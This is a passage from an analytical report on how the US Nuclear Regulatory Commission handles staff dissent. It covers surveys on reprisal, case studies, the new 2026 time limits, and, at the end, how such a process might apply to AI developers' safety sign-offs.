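The NRC's own lists are consistent with her account. *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2025 Commission Papers* includes decisions on three final rules. None of the three appears in *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers*, which does include votes on matters that are not rules, such as an agreement with Wyoming. This is only suggestive, because the agency may add some records late. The first list also omits the decision on a proposed rule on licensing hearings. The Commission must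 have made that decision, because the agency released a page titled *Response to SRM-SECY-25-0097* in April 2026.

The public can still learn how Commissioners voted on a final rule from the session where they affirm their votes. In one NRC transcript, all five answered "aye" when the Secretary asked them to affirm a final rule on environmental reviews. The transcript doesn't include their reasons or show whether any of them considered a dissent.

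An employee who objects to a draft rule still follows the same internal process, and the form still goes to the Commission with the paper. But if the paper is not public, outsiders can no longer find the dissent among its enclosures or read what Commissioners thought of it. Managers could still publish the form separately, and the Federal Register notice would then have to cite it. They may be reluctant to publish it, because a useful dissent usually describes the draft it criticizes. There is no obvious public example of the NRC withholding a dissent for this reason, but outsiders might not know that such a dissent existed.

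Executive Order 14215 does not explain the secrecy around NCP-2025-006. SECY-26-0014 proposed changes to inspection guidance, not a rule, and the NRC published both the paper and the votes. The agency's press release on the decision may have confused some readers because its heading, "EO14300 Rulemaking", refers to a different executive order, on reforming the NRC. If the proposal had been a draft rule, Crowell's written vote, which contains the only public description of the dissenter's argument, would probably have stayed private too.

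## Whether staff use and trust the process

The public non-concurrences may not be typical, since many forms stay internal and issued documents often don't show the dissents that succeeded. Audits and staff surveys give a broader view, although most are now old. They suggest that most NRC employees would be willing to use the process, that few ever do, and that many who did believed it had damaged their careers.

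### How often staff file

In 2010 nobody knew how many non-concurrences there had been, because the Office of Enforcement did not track them. Auditors from the NRC Office of the Inspector General had to search the agency's document system. Staff were supposed to label each form with a special template, but a search for that template found only seven. Other searches, and forms the auditors heard about during their fieldwork, brought the total to 20 from March 2007 to March 2010, and the auditors thought there could be more.

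The agency now tracks its cases, and a chart in the NRC's short staff guide covers each year from 2007 to 2019, on a scale that stops at 25 filings. There seems to be no public total for any later year. If the NRC assigns case numbers in order, NCP-2013-015 suggests at least 15 filings in 2013, and NCP-2025-006 suggests at least six in 2025. Differing professional opinions (DPOs) are rarer. NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004, or two to three a year.

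Harrison (2018) noted in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* that these numbers are small for an agency that makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. A low number can mean that staff settle most disagreements by talking, as the agency wants, or that they keep quiet. An office could have no non-concurrences because its branch chief fixes problems in early drafts, or because staff saw the last person who filed one miss a promotion.

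Changes in the number of filings are just as ambiguous. Filings might rise because employees trust the process more, or because managers have stopped listening to informal objections. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that a rise or fall does not measure effectiveness. They thought it would be better to judge, at the end of each case, how well the participants had followed the agency's values. That would assess people's behavior but would not show whether the NRC made a better decision.

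### Did participants understand the rules?

Between February and June 2010, the Inspector General's auditors interviewed 43 people who had filed a non-concurrence or handled one as a document's sponsor or signer. Under the 2006 rules, the sponsor drafted the agency's answer.

| Finding | Filers (17) | Sponsors (14) | Signers (12) | All (43) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misunderstood their rights, roles or responsibilities | 14 | 12 | 4 | 30 (70%) |
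| Misunderstood the purpose of the process or what to expect from it | 11 | 3 | 8 | 22 (51%) |
| Found the instructions incomplete | 15 | 10 | 7 | 32 (74%) |

The sponsors' confusion about their role was probably the most harmful, because they ran most of the process. Several had filled in and submitted the form for the dissenter. Some had decided on their own whether the form should be public. Some signers did not know that their signature certified that the sponsor had adequately addressed the dissenter's concerns.

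Filers and signers also judged success differently. Some filers thought the process had worked if managers considered their view, while some signers thought it had worked if someone raised a view at all. A signer could therefore think a case had gone well when the filer thought it had failed.

These percentages are good evidence about the early users of the process because the auditors tried to interview every participant they could identify, though they could have missed people who had left the agency or whose forms they never found. The percentages don't cover the rest of the staff, most of whom had never needed to learn the rules. They also don't describe the current process, because the NRC issued new versions of the directive in 2014 and 2020 and revised the whole program again in March 2026.

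Most of the filers were experienced, with 11 of the 17 at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. Senior specialists may review more of the documents that cause disputes, but junior employees may also have felt less able to take the risk of filing.

Despite these problems, the auditors called the process a valuable tool that generally worked as intended. They made eight recommendations, including clearer guidance, training that staff could take at any time, a central store of forms and regular assessments. *Status of Recommendations* (Dingbaum, 2014) reports that by April 2014 the agency had dealt with all of them except the training.

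### Three lower appraisals

Some filers told the auditors that managers had lowered their performance ratings because they filed. The auditors compared all the available appraisals from just before and just after each filing. Three filers received a lower score afterwards, but nothing in the appraisals linked the score to the non-concurrence.

Three cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often ratings fall anyway. Suppose the auditors had appraisals for 17 filers. If 10% of employees get a lower score in a normal year, three or more of the 17 would get one by chance about a quarter of the time. If only 5% do, this would happen about one time in 20. The audit report doesn't give the normal rate or the number of appraisals the auditors compared.

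The absence of a stated link is also weak evidence against retaliation, because a manager who wanted to punish a dissenter would be unlikely to say so in an appraisal. The audit therefore could neither show nor rule out that managers had retaliated. Interviews with the three managers, or a comparison with similar employees who had not filed, would have been more informative.

### What filers said afterwards

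The Office of Enforcement completed an assessment of the process in February 2014, just before the NRC finalized the directive. The assessment drew on the audit, staff surveys, case records, a study of other organizations and a survey of people who had used the process. According to Dingbaum's summary, the office concluded that the process was generally sound and that the vast majority of employees knew about it, supported it and were willing to use it. The office also planned to address concerns about negative consequences.

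The survey of users was much less positive. The NRC released the assessment in June 2014, after Edward Markey, by then a senator, cited it at a hearing. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) listed the main results:

- 75% reported poor performance reviews after filing.
- 63% felt that others had excluded them from work activities.
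- 25% thought they had missed a promotion because of it.
- 25% reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues.
- 32% thought managers had fully considered their views before making a decision.

The article does not give the number of respondents, which could be very small. The first four percentages would fit a group of only eight people (six, five, two and two), but the last would not, so different questions may have gone to different numbers of people. Perhaps only filers who had already reported some negative consequence answered the questions about particular kinds. If so, 75% would greatly overstate the share of filers who reported poor reviews.

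Filers with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond, although others may have stayed silent out of fear. The article reports that the Inspector General had substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews. The auditors had confirmed that three scores fell but had not confirmed why.

In response, an NRC spokesman pointed out that the chief of the agency's risk analysis division had formally objected to a staff paper that January and still had his job. But the chief was a senior manager, and his example offers little reassurance to an engineer whose supervisor is also responsible for the disputed document.

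### What the rest of the staff thought

Some of the best figures on the staff as a whole come from *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns* (Pedersen, 2018), which compiles results from several surveys. Renee Pedersen, who had managed the non-concurrence and DPO programs for years, completed the study in January 2018, and the agency released a redacted copy that June with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (NRC, 2018). The most relevant survey was the Inspector General's 2015 safety culture survey, which included direct questions about the two formal routes.

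| Subject of the question | Result in 2015 |
| --- | --- |
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 77% agreed, up from 45% in 1998 |
| Employees can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% agreed, up from 37% in 2002 |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 49% agreed, down from 57% in 2012; 36% did not know |
| Has heard in the past year of someone who met a negative reaction for a differing view | 20% |
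| The formal routes harm career development | About a third agreed; about half did not know |
| Would be willing to use the formal routes | About 62% would; about 15% would not |

Of the 15% of responding employees who were unwilling to use the routes, 82% (about one in eight of all respondents) gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. About another quarter of respondents were unsure, and they were not asked why.

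Most employees said they were willing to use these routes, though a third thought that doing so was bad for careers. Some may have been prepared to accept that risk. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would use a route than to file a form when a manager wants a document signed soon.

The 20% figure shows how widely such stories had spread, but not how many employees had suffered, because hundreds of people could have heard the same well-known story. Still, a story can deter people even if it is inaccurate.

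Trust had clearly improved since the 1990s, but survey answers about speaking up and about telling superiors the truth had not changed significantly since 2009. In a separate government-wide survey in 2017, 69% of NRC respondents believed they could raise concerns or different opinions without negative consequences, up from 65% a year earlier. Of the employees who answered an exit survey between January 2014 and March 2017, 7% named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision to leave.

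The next safety culture survey was delayed from fiscal year 2019 to 2020. The 2015 survey appears to be the latest with detailed public figures on the process, so there is little public evidence on whether the 2020 directive or the March 2026 revision made staff more willing to dissent.

### How common is reprisal?

The study did not establish that reprisal was widespread or that the NRC had a "chilled work environment", one in which several people, or whole groups, believe managers discourage or punish dissent. Pedersen asked the Inspector General, the employees' union, and the agency's personnel, legal and civil rights offices how many reports of reprisal they had received. They appeared to have received five in three years, across all kinds of work-related dissent. The number was uncertain because one complaint could have gone to several offices.

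At least two things could explain why so many filers described bad treatment in surveys but so few people reported it. Employees might fear that nobody would believe them or that complaining would bring more retaliation, and they might doubt that the review would be independent. Some filers may also have suspected unfair treatment without having enough evidence to make a complaint, since an employee rarely knows, for example, why someone else got a promotion.

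NRC staff wrote in the study that perception was "as important as reality". That is reasonable if the question is whether people will speak up, since even a false belief about reprisal can silence an engineer. The difference between perception and reality matters more when the agency chooses a remedy. If managers are punishing dissenters, the agency needs to investigate and discipline those managers, but better communication might be enough if they are not.

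Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had requested the study. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) argued that the surveys proved the NRC had a chilled work environment by its own definition. He was probably right, but the definition is so broad that many large organizations would meet it. He made a more damaging comparison with the industry, writing that the NRC had intervened at nuclear plants where smaller groups of workers were afraid to raise safety concerns.

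The Office of Enforcement surveyed filers again, this time about cases closed from 2014 to 2016. A smaller share of non-concurrence filers believed that their performance evaluations had suffered, but fewer filers responded, so the improvement might only reflect who answered. The NRC removed all the percentages from the public copy. Lochbaum also objected to the redactions.

Someone gave Lochbaum an unredacted page about DPO filers. The percentages suggested that nine people had answered the first survey. In the second, every result was either 0% or 100%, which could mean that only one person had replied.

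The NRC rejected his appeal, arguing that many filers' names were public and that readers could work out an individual's answer if "all" or "none" of the respondents had felt a certain way. This is a real risk with such a small group, but the agency acknowledged that its own staff could read the unredacted study. The managers best placed to harm a filer could therefore see the figures, while outsiders could not check whether conditions had improved.

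The agency had been slow to address retaliation. In December 2014 it planned to have a process for responding to retaliation claims in place by 30 June 2015. In January 2018 Pedersen found that it still had no specific procedure for investigating reprisal against dissenters. That June, the EDO decided to act on seven of the study's nine suggestions, including one to add a survey question on whether employees had experienced reprisal themselves.

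The NRC's April 2019 *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* now called the missing procedure a "neutral fact-finding process" for employees who alleged retaliation. The EDO was due to choose an approach by the end of June 2019, four years after the original deadline. The agency had completed another assessment of both formal routes in December 2018, and the EDO was reviewing its recommendations.

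### Protections and where to complain

The directives on non-concurrences, DPOs and the Open Door Policy all prohibit reprisal, which the NRC uses as a term that includes both harassment by colleagues and punishment by managers. "Retaliation" is a narrower term for an adverse personnel action, such as a lower appraisal or a lost promotion, that an employer takes, recommends or threatens because of the dissent. Whistleblower laws prohibit retaliation, but a filer whose colleagues only avoid her may have no legal claim.

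The directives in force at the time of the study required managers to act on any allegation of reprisal and to make sure that a planned personnel action was not retaliation for a dissent, but they gave no one authority to investigate. The agency's anti-harassment policy covered harassment based on characteristics such as race, sex or age, and retaliation for discrimination complaints, but not retaliation for dissent. Many employees apparently did not realize this.

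A filer could complain in several places, each with its own drawback:

| Where to complain | What it offers | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NRC Office of the Inspector General | Can investigate alleged retaliation | May refer the case to the filer's own management |
| US Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency | Investigates and prosecutes retaliation against federal whistleblowers | The dissent has to count as whistleblowing |
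| NRC grievance procedures | Cover retaliation for a differing view | Managers involved in the dispute may handle the grievance |
| US Department of Labor | Handles complaints under a nuclear whistleblower law | The government's immunity probably bars complaints against the NRC |

The second drawback could matter for many non-concurrences. Whistleblowing normally means disclosing what an employee reasonably believes is evidence of a legal violation, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Michael Peck's claim that Diablo Canyon was not complying with its license would probably fit this definition better than a complaint that a document is badly explained. An employee deciding whether to file may not know whether her concern qualifies.

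In 2015, the NRC added material to its staff training telling employees that the nuclear whistleblower law protected them. The agency removed the material in 2017 because it was unsettled whether the law covered them.

The union agreement also used to protect many employees by explicitly prohibiting retaliation for using the non-concurrence process and letting them file a grievance if the agency retaliated. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes the agreement as one that "formerly covered certain NRC employees", so those employees appear to have lost this protection. They can presumably use the grievance procedure for employees outside the union's bargaining unit, and the directive's ban on reprisal does not depend on the agreement.

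### How often does a dissent change the document?

The NRC does not appear to have published how many non-concurrences have made a difference. In 2018 Harrison recommended that the agency track which non-concurrences and differing professional opinions "made a positive difference", which suggests that it was not already doing so.

The figure would depend heavily on what counts as a change. The staff made small edits after John Ma's and Peck's dissents, for example, but neither man got what he wanted. A useful count would distinguish between edits to the text, changes the filer asked for, and changes to a plant or a rule. It would still miss cases where managers fixed a problem early because they expected someone to file.

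Many of the people Harrison interviewed thought the NRC would keep both routes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express a view and get a response. That is a fair reason to have them, but employees would have little reason to risk their careers on a process that never changed anything.

### A document that changed

In 2013 the NRC was finishing an assessment of licensing issues for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a gas-cooled reactor that the Department of Energy was planning. Donald Carlson and two other senior project managers had helped write the assessment and had already concurred. They then decided that it could mislead future readers at the NRC, and filed a non-concurrence, NCP-2013-015.

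The three filers thought the Department of Energy's discussion of a Commission goal it had cited was confusing. The goal is that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. It applies to all accidents combined, so each type of accident has to be much rarer than that. If ten types of accident each caused core damage once in 50,000 years, damage would happen about once in 5,000 years, twice as often as the goal allows. In addition, the Commission had written the goal for water-cooled reactors, whose cores can melt quickly. The filers expected damage in a gas-cooled reactor to be limited and to develop very slowly.

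They had noticed the problem earlier but left it out because it had little bearing on gas-cooled reactors. They changed their minds after reading material from a flooding workshop, in which a Commissioner had quoted a later Commission statement on a related point. They realized that colleagues who knew this guidance well might apply it to the wrong kind of reactor, so they proposed three explanatory paragraphs.

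The division director rejected the paragraphs in November 2013, writing that the staff had already done "a more than adequate job" of stating their case. In Section B of the form, the filers' supervisor agreed that the document was clear enough and did not think it was worth delaying.

Managers then delayed the document anyway and revised major sections for unrelated reasons, including work that followed the Fukushima accident. The NRC explained in Section C that this removed the main reason for rejecting the paragraphs. The staff added all three, changing only the third to match the rest of the revised document. The agency issued the assessment on 17 July 2014 and included the non-concurrence in its public package.

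The form's cover page appears to show that one of the three filers then concurred and the other two did not, but it gives no reasons. The package contains a second non-concurrence on the assessment, NRC case NCP-2014-007, so the added paragraphs did not end the disagreement over the document.

Managers thought the paragraphs offered a small benefit that did not justify a delay, and they accepted the text once the delay no longer mattered. They never said the paragraphs were necessary. The filers also helped their case by supplying ready-to-use wording, which is much easier to accept than a request for a redesigned wall or a shutdown. The form probably helped too, because without it the director's email might have ended the matter, and nobody would have had to reconsider the paragraphs when the schedule changed.

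## How quickly a non-concurrence must be resolved

Until March 2026 the NRC had no time limit for resolving a non-concurrence, and cases took an average of 59 business days (about 12 weeks). The agency now aims to finish in 11 to 15 business days. Everyone involved benefits if it can give the same answer sooner. But some technical objections take weeks to check, and an executive with a deadline may reject one because nobody has had time to find out whether it is right.

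### When the due date set the pace

The NRC's 2020 directive required participants to aim to resolve a non-concurrence by the disputed document's due date. If that left too little time for an informed decision, the document signer was supposed to move the date, and the agency accepted that some documents would be late.

The directive also told managers not to hold the dissenter, the coordinator or anyone else in the process accountable for a delay. Suppose the diesel generator amendment is due on 1 July, the electrical engineer files her dissent on 20 June, and a proper analysis of a week-long storm would take a month. The branch chief should move the date and not blame her. The company would still have to wait, though, and everyone in the concurrence chain would know that her dissent caused the delay.

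If the branch chief refused to move the date, the coordinator would have only about seven business days, less than the new targets allow. Under the old rule, there was enough time for a difficult non-concurrence only if managers were willing to delay the document.

### What filers and managers complained about

In 2018 the Office of Enforcement ran a project to improve both formal dissent procedures, the non-concurrence and the DPO. Harrison, who led it, collected more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions from earlier assessments, written comments and interviews. The interviewees included top managers, people who had filed or handled dissents, and outsiders from two power companies, the industry's lobby group and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

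Harrison divided the concerns into those about effectiveness (how much the procedures improved the agency's decisions) and those about efficiency (how few resources they used without making the outcome worse). Filers complained mostly about effectiveness, while the managers who decided their cases complained mostly about efficiency. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge because the procedures had to become more effective while taking fewer staff hours.

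The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not confirm or refute others, such as doubts about reviewers' independence or objectivity. This probably gave the managers' side an advantage, because anyone can show that a case took five months, but a filer who thinks the coordinator never took her seriously has no data to support her.

Senior managers largely agreed that the NRC should not make it harder to file a dissent, and that the effort spent on each one should match its importance. The project looked at the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organization, which accepts non-concurrences only on its management directives, and only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. The NRC's managers preferred to accept every eligible dissent and spend less time on the minor ones, rather than set limits like these.

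Most of Harrison's ideas for saving time were about DPOs. A "tiger team" of respected experts would first assess each DPO's urgency, significance and complexity. An office head could then decide the case without a panel if, for example, the issue had already been reviewed thoroughly and there was no new information. Harrison also wanted filers under both procedures to rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of their issue as high, medium or low.

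But Harrison expected the greatest benefit from better handling of the people involved, for example by an ombudsman who could settle conflicts early. The report attributed many of the biggest problems to poor interpersonal skills, which led people to avoid each other and put off decisions. A shorter deadline might make people talk sooner, but it would not improve those skills.

### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

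Congress took up the issue in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors. According to Nuclear News, Congress directed the NRC to consider updating its process for differing professional opinions so that an opinion's effects on decisions and schedules would be "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". The Act did not set a deadline for answering these opinions.

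The wording is a little odd, because a DPO takes staff time but does not suspend the position it challenges and normally delays nothing. A non-concurrence affects schedules much more directly because it can hold up a signature. The NRC applied the instruction to both.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 put much broader pressure on the agency. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026), the order accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". It told the agency to rewrite its regulations and guidance, set licensing deadlines backed by caps on the fees it can charge, and cut staff outside reactor licensing.

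A slow non-concurrence matters more now that the NRC is introducing 18-month timelines for licensing reviews. If a non-concurrence held everything up for 59 business days, it would use 16% of the roughly 375 business days in that period, compared with 4% if it took 15. Staff can often continue other work in the meantime, so the actual delay may be shorter. But a non-concurrence can only begin once a document is in concurrence, near the end of the review, when there may be little time left to absorb any delay.

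### The new targets

The NRC announced a first version of the new limits in *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, a report to Congress dated 10 July 2025. It put a revised version into effect in March 2026.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | No limit; 59 business days on average | Goal of 135 business days, plus up to 92 for an appeal |
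| July 2025 plan | 20 days | 30 days, with no appeal |
| March 2026 target | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |

The 59-day average is less reliable than it looks because the NRC compiled it from several sources, covering a period when the program changed. The 135 days for DPOs was a goal that the agency did not always meet, so the actual reduction could be larger than the table shows.

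The NRC may not have tightened the limits between July and March. It did not say whether the first plan's 20 and 30 days were business days. If they were calendar days, they were about the same as the upper limits of 15 and 21 business days.

Both limits in the July plan applied only after the employee had gone through the Open Door Policy, which the agency would use to decide whether a formal procedure was needed. If that is still the rule, an employee could wait much longer than 15 days from first complaint to answer. Longstreth and colleagues describe a similar problem with short deadlines for environmental reviews at other agencies. Some understaffed agencies delayed starting the clock, so the deadline did not make the process faster.

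### How the NRC plans to save the time

The least controversial change is that the people assigned to a dissent now work only on it until they finish, rather than fitting it around their normal jobs. A case that needs eight full days of work takes eight weeks if the coordinator can spare one day a week, but it can be finished in eight business days if the coordinator works on it full-time, with no loss of quality.

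Working full time does not help the coordinator while they are waiting for someone else. A company may need weeks to produce a new calculation, and an outside consultant may not be available immediately. In the diesel generator case, screening, the supervisor's comments, the summary of issues, and recirculation might take seven of the 15 days, even if everyone responds quickly. That leaves eight days to analyze the storm and decide what to do about it.

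The agency also rates each dissent by its safety significance. Under the July 2025 plan, the rating determined what happened next:

- **High:** the NRC moves the issue to another process, such as its procedure for making decisions about urgent safety problems.
- **Medium:** staff check for gaps in the rules or guidance and for possible violations, and a manager then decides how to resolve the issue.
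- **Low:** staff document the issue and close it without further action.

By March 2026 the agency was describing this more simply, as spending more resources on more significant issues. It does not appear to have published the questions in its screening tool or the thresholds between the ratings. It is also unclear whether a highly significant dissent still moves to another process. If it does, the agency could count the case as finished within 15 days while engineers were still working on the problem, and the rules for the other process might not require the agency to hold the disputed document in the meantime.

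The new check for issues the NRC has already addressed saves time if an employee keeps raising a point that managers have answered properly. But in Harrison's example of a repeated issue that needed no panel, there was no new information and the decision-maker was confident in the earlier review. Without similar conditions, managers could use the check to avoid reconsidering an issue they answered poorly the first time.

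The July 2025 plan also dropped appeals of DPO decisions. According to the NRC, employees had submitted 63 DPOs since 2008 and appealed 25 of the decisions, but only one appeal had changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals were not worth the resources.

This low success rate does not show that the other 24 decisions were right, because the EDO, who decided most appeals, may have been reluctant to overrule a senior colleague. Harrison's proposal would have kept appeals even for cases that an office head decided without a panel, so that quick decisions could still be reviewed. Nuclear News did not mention appeals in its account of the March revision.

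### Two pilots

The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences before March 2026 and finished them in 7.5 business days on average. Mike King, the EDO, told Nuclear News that both had "easily" met the new targets.

This shows that the agency can resolve some dissents very quickly. But two cases are too few to show much else, especially since King did not say what they were about, and they could have been minor or major disputes. King also did not say whether the documents changed or what the filers thought of the answers.

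There also appear to be no public results from the months since March. Completion times alone would not be enough to judge the change anyway, because the average would not rise if an employee with a valid objection kept quiet, or if the employee spoke up and the agency wrongly rejected the objection. Harrison identified these as two outcomes that the NRC has to avoid.

### What 15 days would have meant for the AP1000

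John Ma's dissent about the AP1000 shield building is dated 27 September 2010. Under a limit of 15 business days, the agency's answer would have been due on 19 October, allowing for a federal holiday. His colleagues' technical response was dated Sunday, 17 October, which would have left Thomas Bergman two business days to read it, consider Ma's side and write the answer. Under a limit of 11 business days, the answer would have been due on 13 October, four days before the date of the technical response.

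The NRC had a public version of the whole exchange by 3 December, at most 46 business days after Ma's dissent. The extra weeks gave Ma time to write a rebuttal, which Bergman could weigh before he decided. The 2020 rules included no rebuttal step, so a filer today might not get a chance to respond even without a deadline.

A 15-day limit might not have changed the decision. Bergman relied mainly on calculations that Westinghouse and the staff had already done, and the staff had been discussing the building with the company for a year. Three engineers working full-time could perhaps have written their response in a week. The limit would more likely have made the explanation worse, because detailed answers like the ones Ma received are easy to cut when time is short.

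The BWRX-300 dispute of 2025 took almost exactly the average time. The dissenters' form was dated 16 April and management rejected the dissent on 14 July, 60 business days later. A 15-day limit would have expired on 7 May, five weeks before the agency's lawyers completed their review of the letter. To meet that limit, managers would have had to get the lawyers to work faster, which was perhaps possible, or decide a dispute about the meaning of a regulation without them.

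DPOs may be harder to speed up. Ma's took from July 2012 to February 2015, far too long for someone who believed a certified building was unsafe. But a panel that needed a new aircraft impact analysis could hardly commission it, check it and write a report in 21 business days.

### Why faster answers could be better

King justified the change by saying that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and employees formally dispute about ten or fewer of them, often over issues of little safety significance. "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important," he said.

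The small number of cases is also a reason not to worry too much about the delays they cause. Ten slow dissents a year cannot explain why a large agency is slow, but they could cause serious trouble for the few companies whose applications they affect. A minor objection should not hold up a reactor license for three months.

*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports similar complaints from a workshop and interviews with former commissioners, managers and staff. The participants valued the formal procedures, and one said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO." But they thought the agency spent too much effort on minor issues. They noted that some filers only wanted the agency to acknowledge and record their view. Long investigations and long arguments over a document's wording waste time in such cases, and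 some participants said the arguments over wording could even produce a worse answer.

A quick decision can also help dissenters. The contested position stays in force during a DPO, so delay favors the agency. If Michael Peck had been right about Diablo Canyon, an answer within 21 business days would have been much more useful than one after 302 days. In a non-concurrence, delay tends to help the dissenter, because the document normally waits and managers have a reason to look for a compromise. But delay also keeps the dissenter unpopular for longer, which matters because many past filers believed dissenting had hurt their careers.

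### Who decides what is significant?

The screening tool works well if everyone agrees on how much an issue matters. For example, an employee might think a document explains a rule badly but admit that nobody will get hurt. Ma and his colleagues, however, disagreed about how significant the problem was.

A screener using the July 2025 ratings could therefore have rated Ma's dissent high or low, depending on whose calculations they believed. A high rating would have sent it to a process for urgent problems, and a low one would have closed it without further action. The screener would have had to settle much of the dispute before the review began.

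Peck's dissent would have been easier to rate, because he argued that PG&E was not complying with its license, and the medium rating explicitly covers possible violations. A screener who considered only immediate danger might still have rated it low, since Peck did not claim there was any.

Lutz and Cole recommended matching the response to an issue's safety significance, although a former commissioner told them that "risk is in the eye of the beholder." They suggested copying a process that NRC inspectors use to stop work on very minor questions. The inspectors must record their reasons for stopping, and they can return to a question if new information appears. Both safeguards would be useful for dissents. Letting the filer see the significance rating and reply to it would also help, because she may know of a danger the screener missed.

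Significance is also a poor guide to how long a review should take. A wrong number in a safety limit is a serious mistake but can be easy to confirm, while a fairly minor question about an old regulation can take weeks of reading. For this reason, the 2020 directive listed complexity separately from safety significance, along with urgency and the participants' other work. The new targets vary with significance, but Nuclear News reported no allowance for complexity.

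Closing minor cases quickly can also prevent useful changes. In the 2013 case about a gas-cooled reactor, the staff added the filers' paragraphs only after the document had fallen behind schedule for other reasons. Under a 15-day limit, the case would probably have ended with the division director's refusal. The paragraphs were not vital, but they improved the document and took almost no effort to add.

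### Pressure to license faster

The NRC is making this change while its leaders want more reactors licensed sooner. Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the chairman, Ho Nieh, told an energy conference in June that regulators had to act more quickly because demand for power was growing rapidly. A manager who hears this from the chairman may be more inclined to see a dissent as an obstacle, even without meaning to.

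The July 2025 plan also called for new performance measures to hold people accountable for the dissent process. If these mainly track completion times, coordinators and approvers will have a personal reason to finish quickly. That would fit badly with the 2020 rule against holding participants accountable for late documents. The NRC could avoid this problem by also checking the quality of the answers.

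The agency may also have fewer experts to write them. It lost more than 10% of its workforce in the first year of Trump's second term, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Taking an engineer off other work for two weeks is harder in a smaller office, and the person best able to assess a dissent may also be the one most needed on a reactor review. Longstreth and colleagues do not discuss dissents, but they warn against letting "arbitrary timelines" displace necessary analysis. They think adequate staffing is the key to meeting deadlines.

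Dissenters may also have fewer chances to be heard elsewhere. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC announced a rule in November 2026 that limits reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel and safety-significant issues, partly to help meet the deadlines under Executive Order 14300. Under the rule, the committee would probably still have reviewed Ma's unusual wall. But an engineer who objects to a more familiar design may no longer be able to explain the problem to independent experts, which makes the NRC's own response to the objection more important.

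The employees' union may have less influence over the rules as well. Harrison listed the union among the key stakeholders of the 2018 project. In August 2025 the NRC (2025) removed references to the union agreement from its directive on writing other directives, citing an executive order that excludes agencies from the federal labor relations program. This does not show whether the union opposed the March revision or whether the agency consulted employees in some other way.

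In a letter of 18 September 2026, two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, requested every non-concurrence and DPO about changes made under Executive Order 14300, together with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). By their count, the order had led to 27 rulemakings and affected 71 guidance documents. They did not criticize the new time limits, but the responses written since March would show how thoroughly managers answer a dissent when they have three weeks or less.

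## Applying the process to an AI developer's safety sign-off

AI developers work on shorter schedules than the NRC. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went through four versions of its most capable model, Claude Mythos, between April and November 2026, and published a finding on the risk from each. Someone has to draft each finding and someone has to approve it, and an employee who thinks it is wrong may not have long to object.

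Neither the NRC nor the companies appear to have proposed applying the NRC's process to such a finding. The application described here is inferred from the NRC's rules and the companies' published policies.

### Who approves a safety determination now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, internal experts draft the report, and the company asks other staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the report with this feedback. They approve the report and decide what to do about the models as a result.

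Afterwards they must share the report, the feedback and their decision with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Like the non-concurrence process, the policy requires written criticism to reach the approvers before they approve. But it does not require anyone to answer the criticism, and it seems to allow sending the approvers only a summary. It also has no step in which the experts concur individually, so a critic has no signature to withhold.

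The procedure also covers only Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model and its test results. The policy has no rule on how feedback on a system card reaches the approver. It requires only that the RSO approve relevant deployment decisions.

The table describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Both companies may have changed their procedures since then.

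| Developer | Who drafts and reviews | Who approves | Must a written dissent reach the approver first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Risk Reports) | Internal experts draft; other staff and usually some outsiders comment | Chief executive and RSO | Yes, as part of the internal feedback, but nobody has to answer it |
| OpenAI | Staff prepare reports on capabilities and safeguards; a Safety Advisory Group reviews them | Company leadership, which can also decide without the group | There appears to be no such rule |
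| Google DeepMind | Staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body | There appears to be no such rule |

### An imagined dissent about Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and gave a low rating to the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developer did not intend. Suppose one of its evaluators had refused to concur because she thought the tests understated the risk. The evaluator, her dissent and the company's response are imagined, but the rating and the test results are real.

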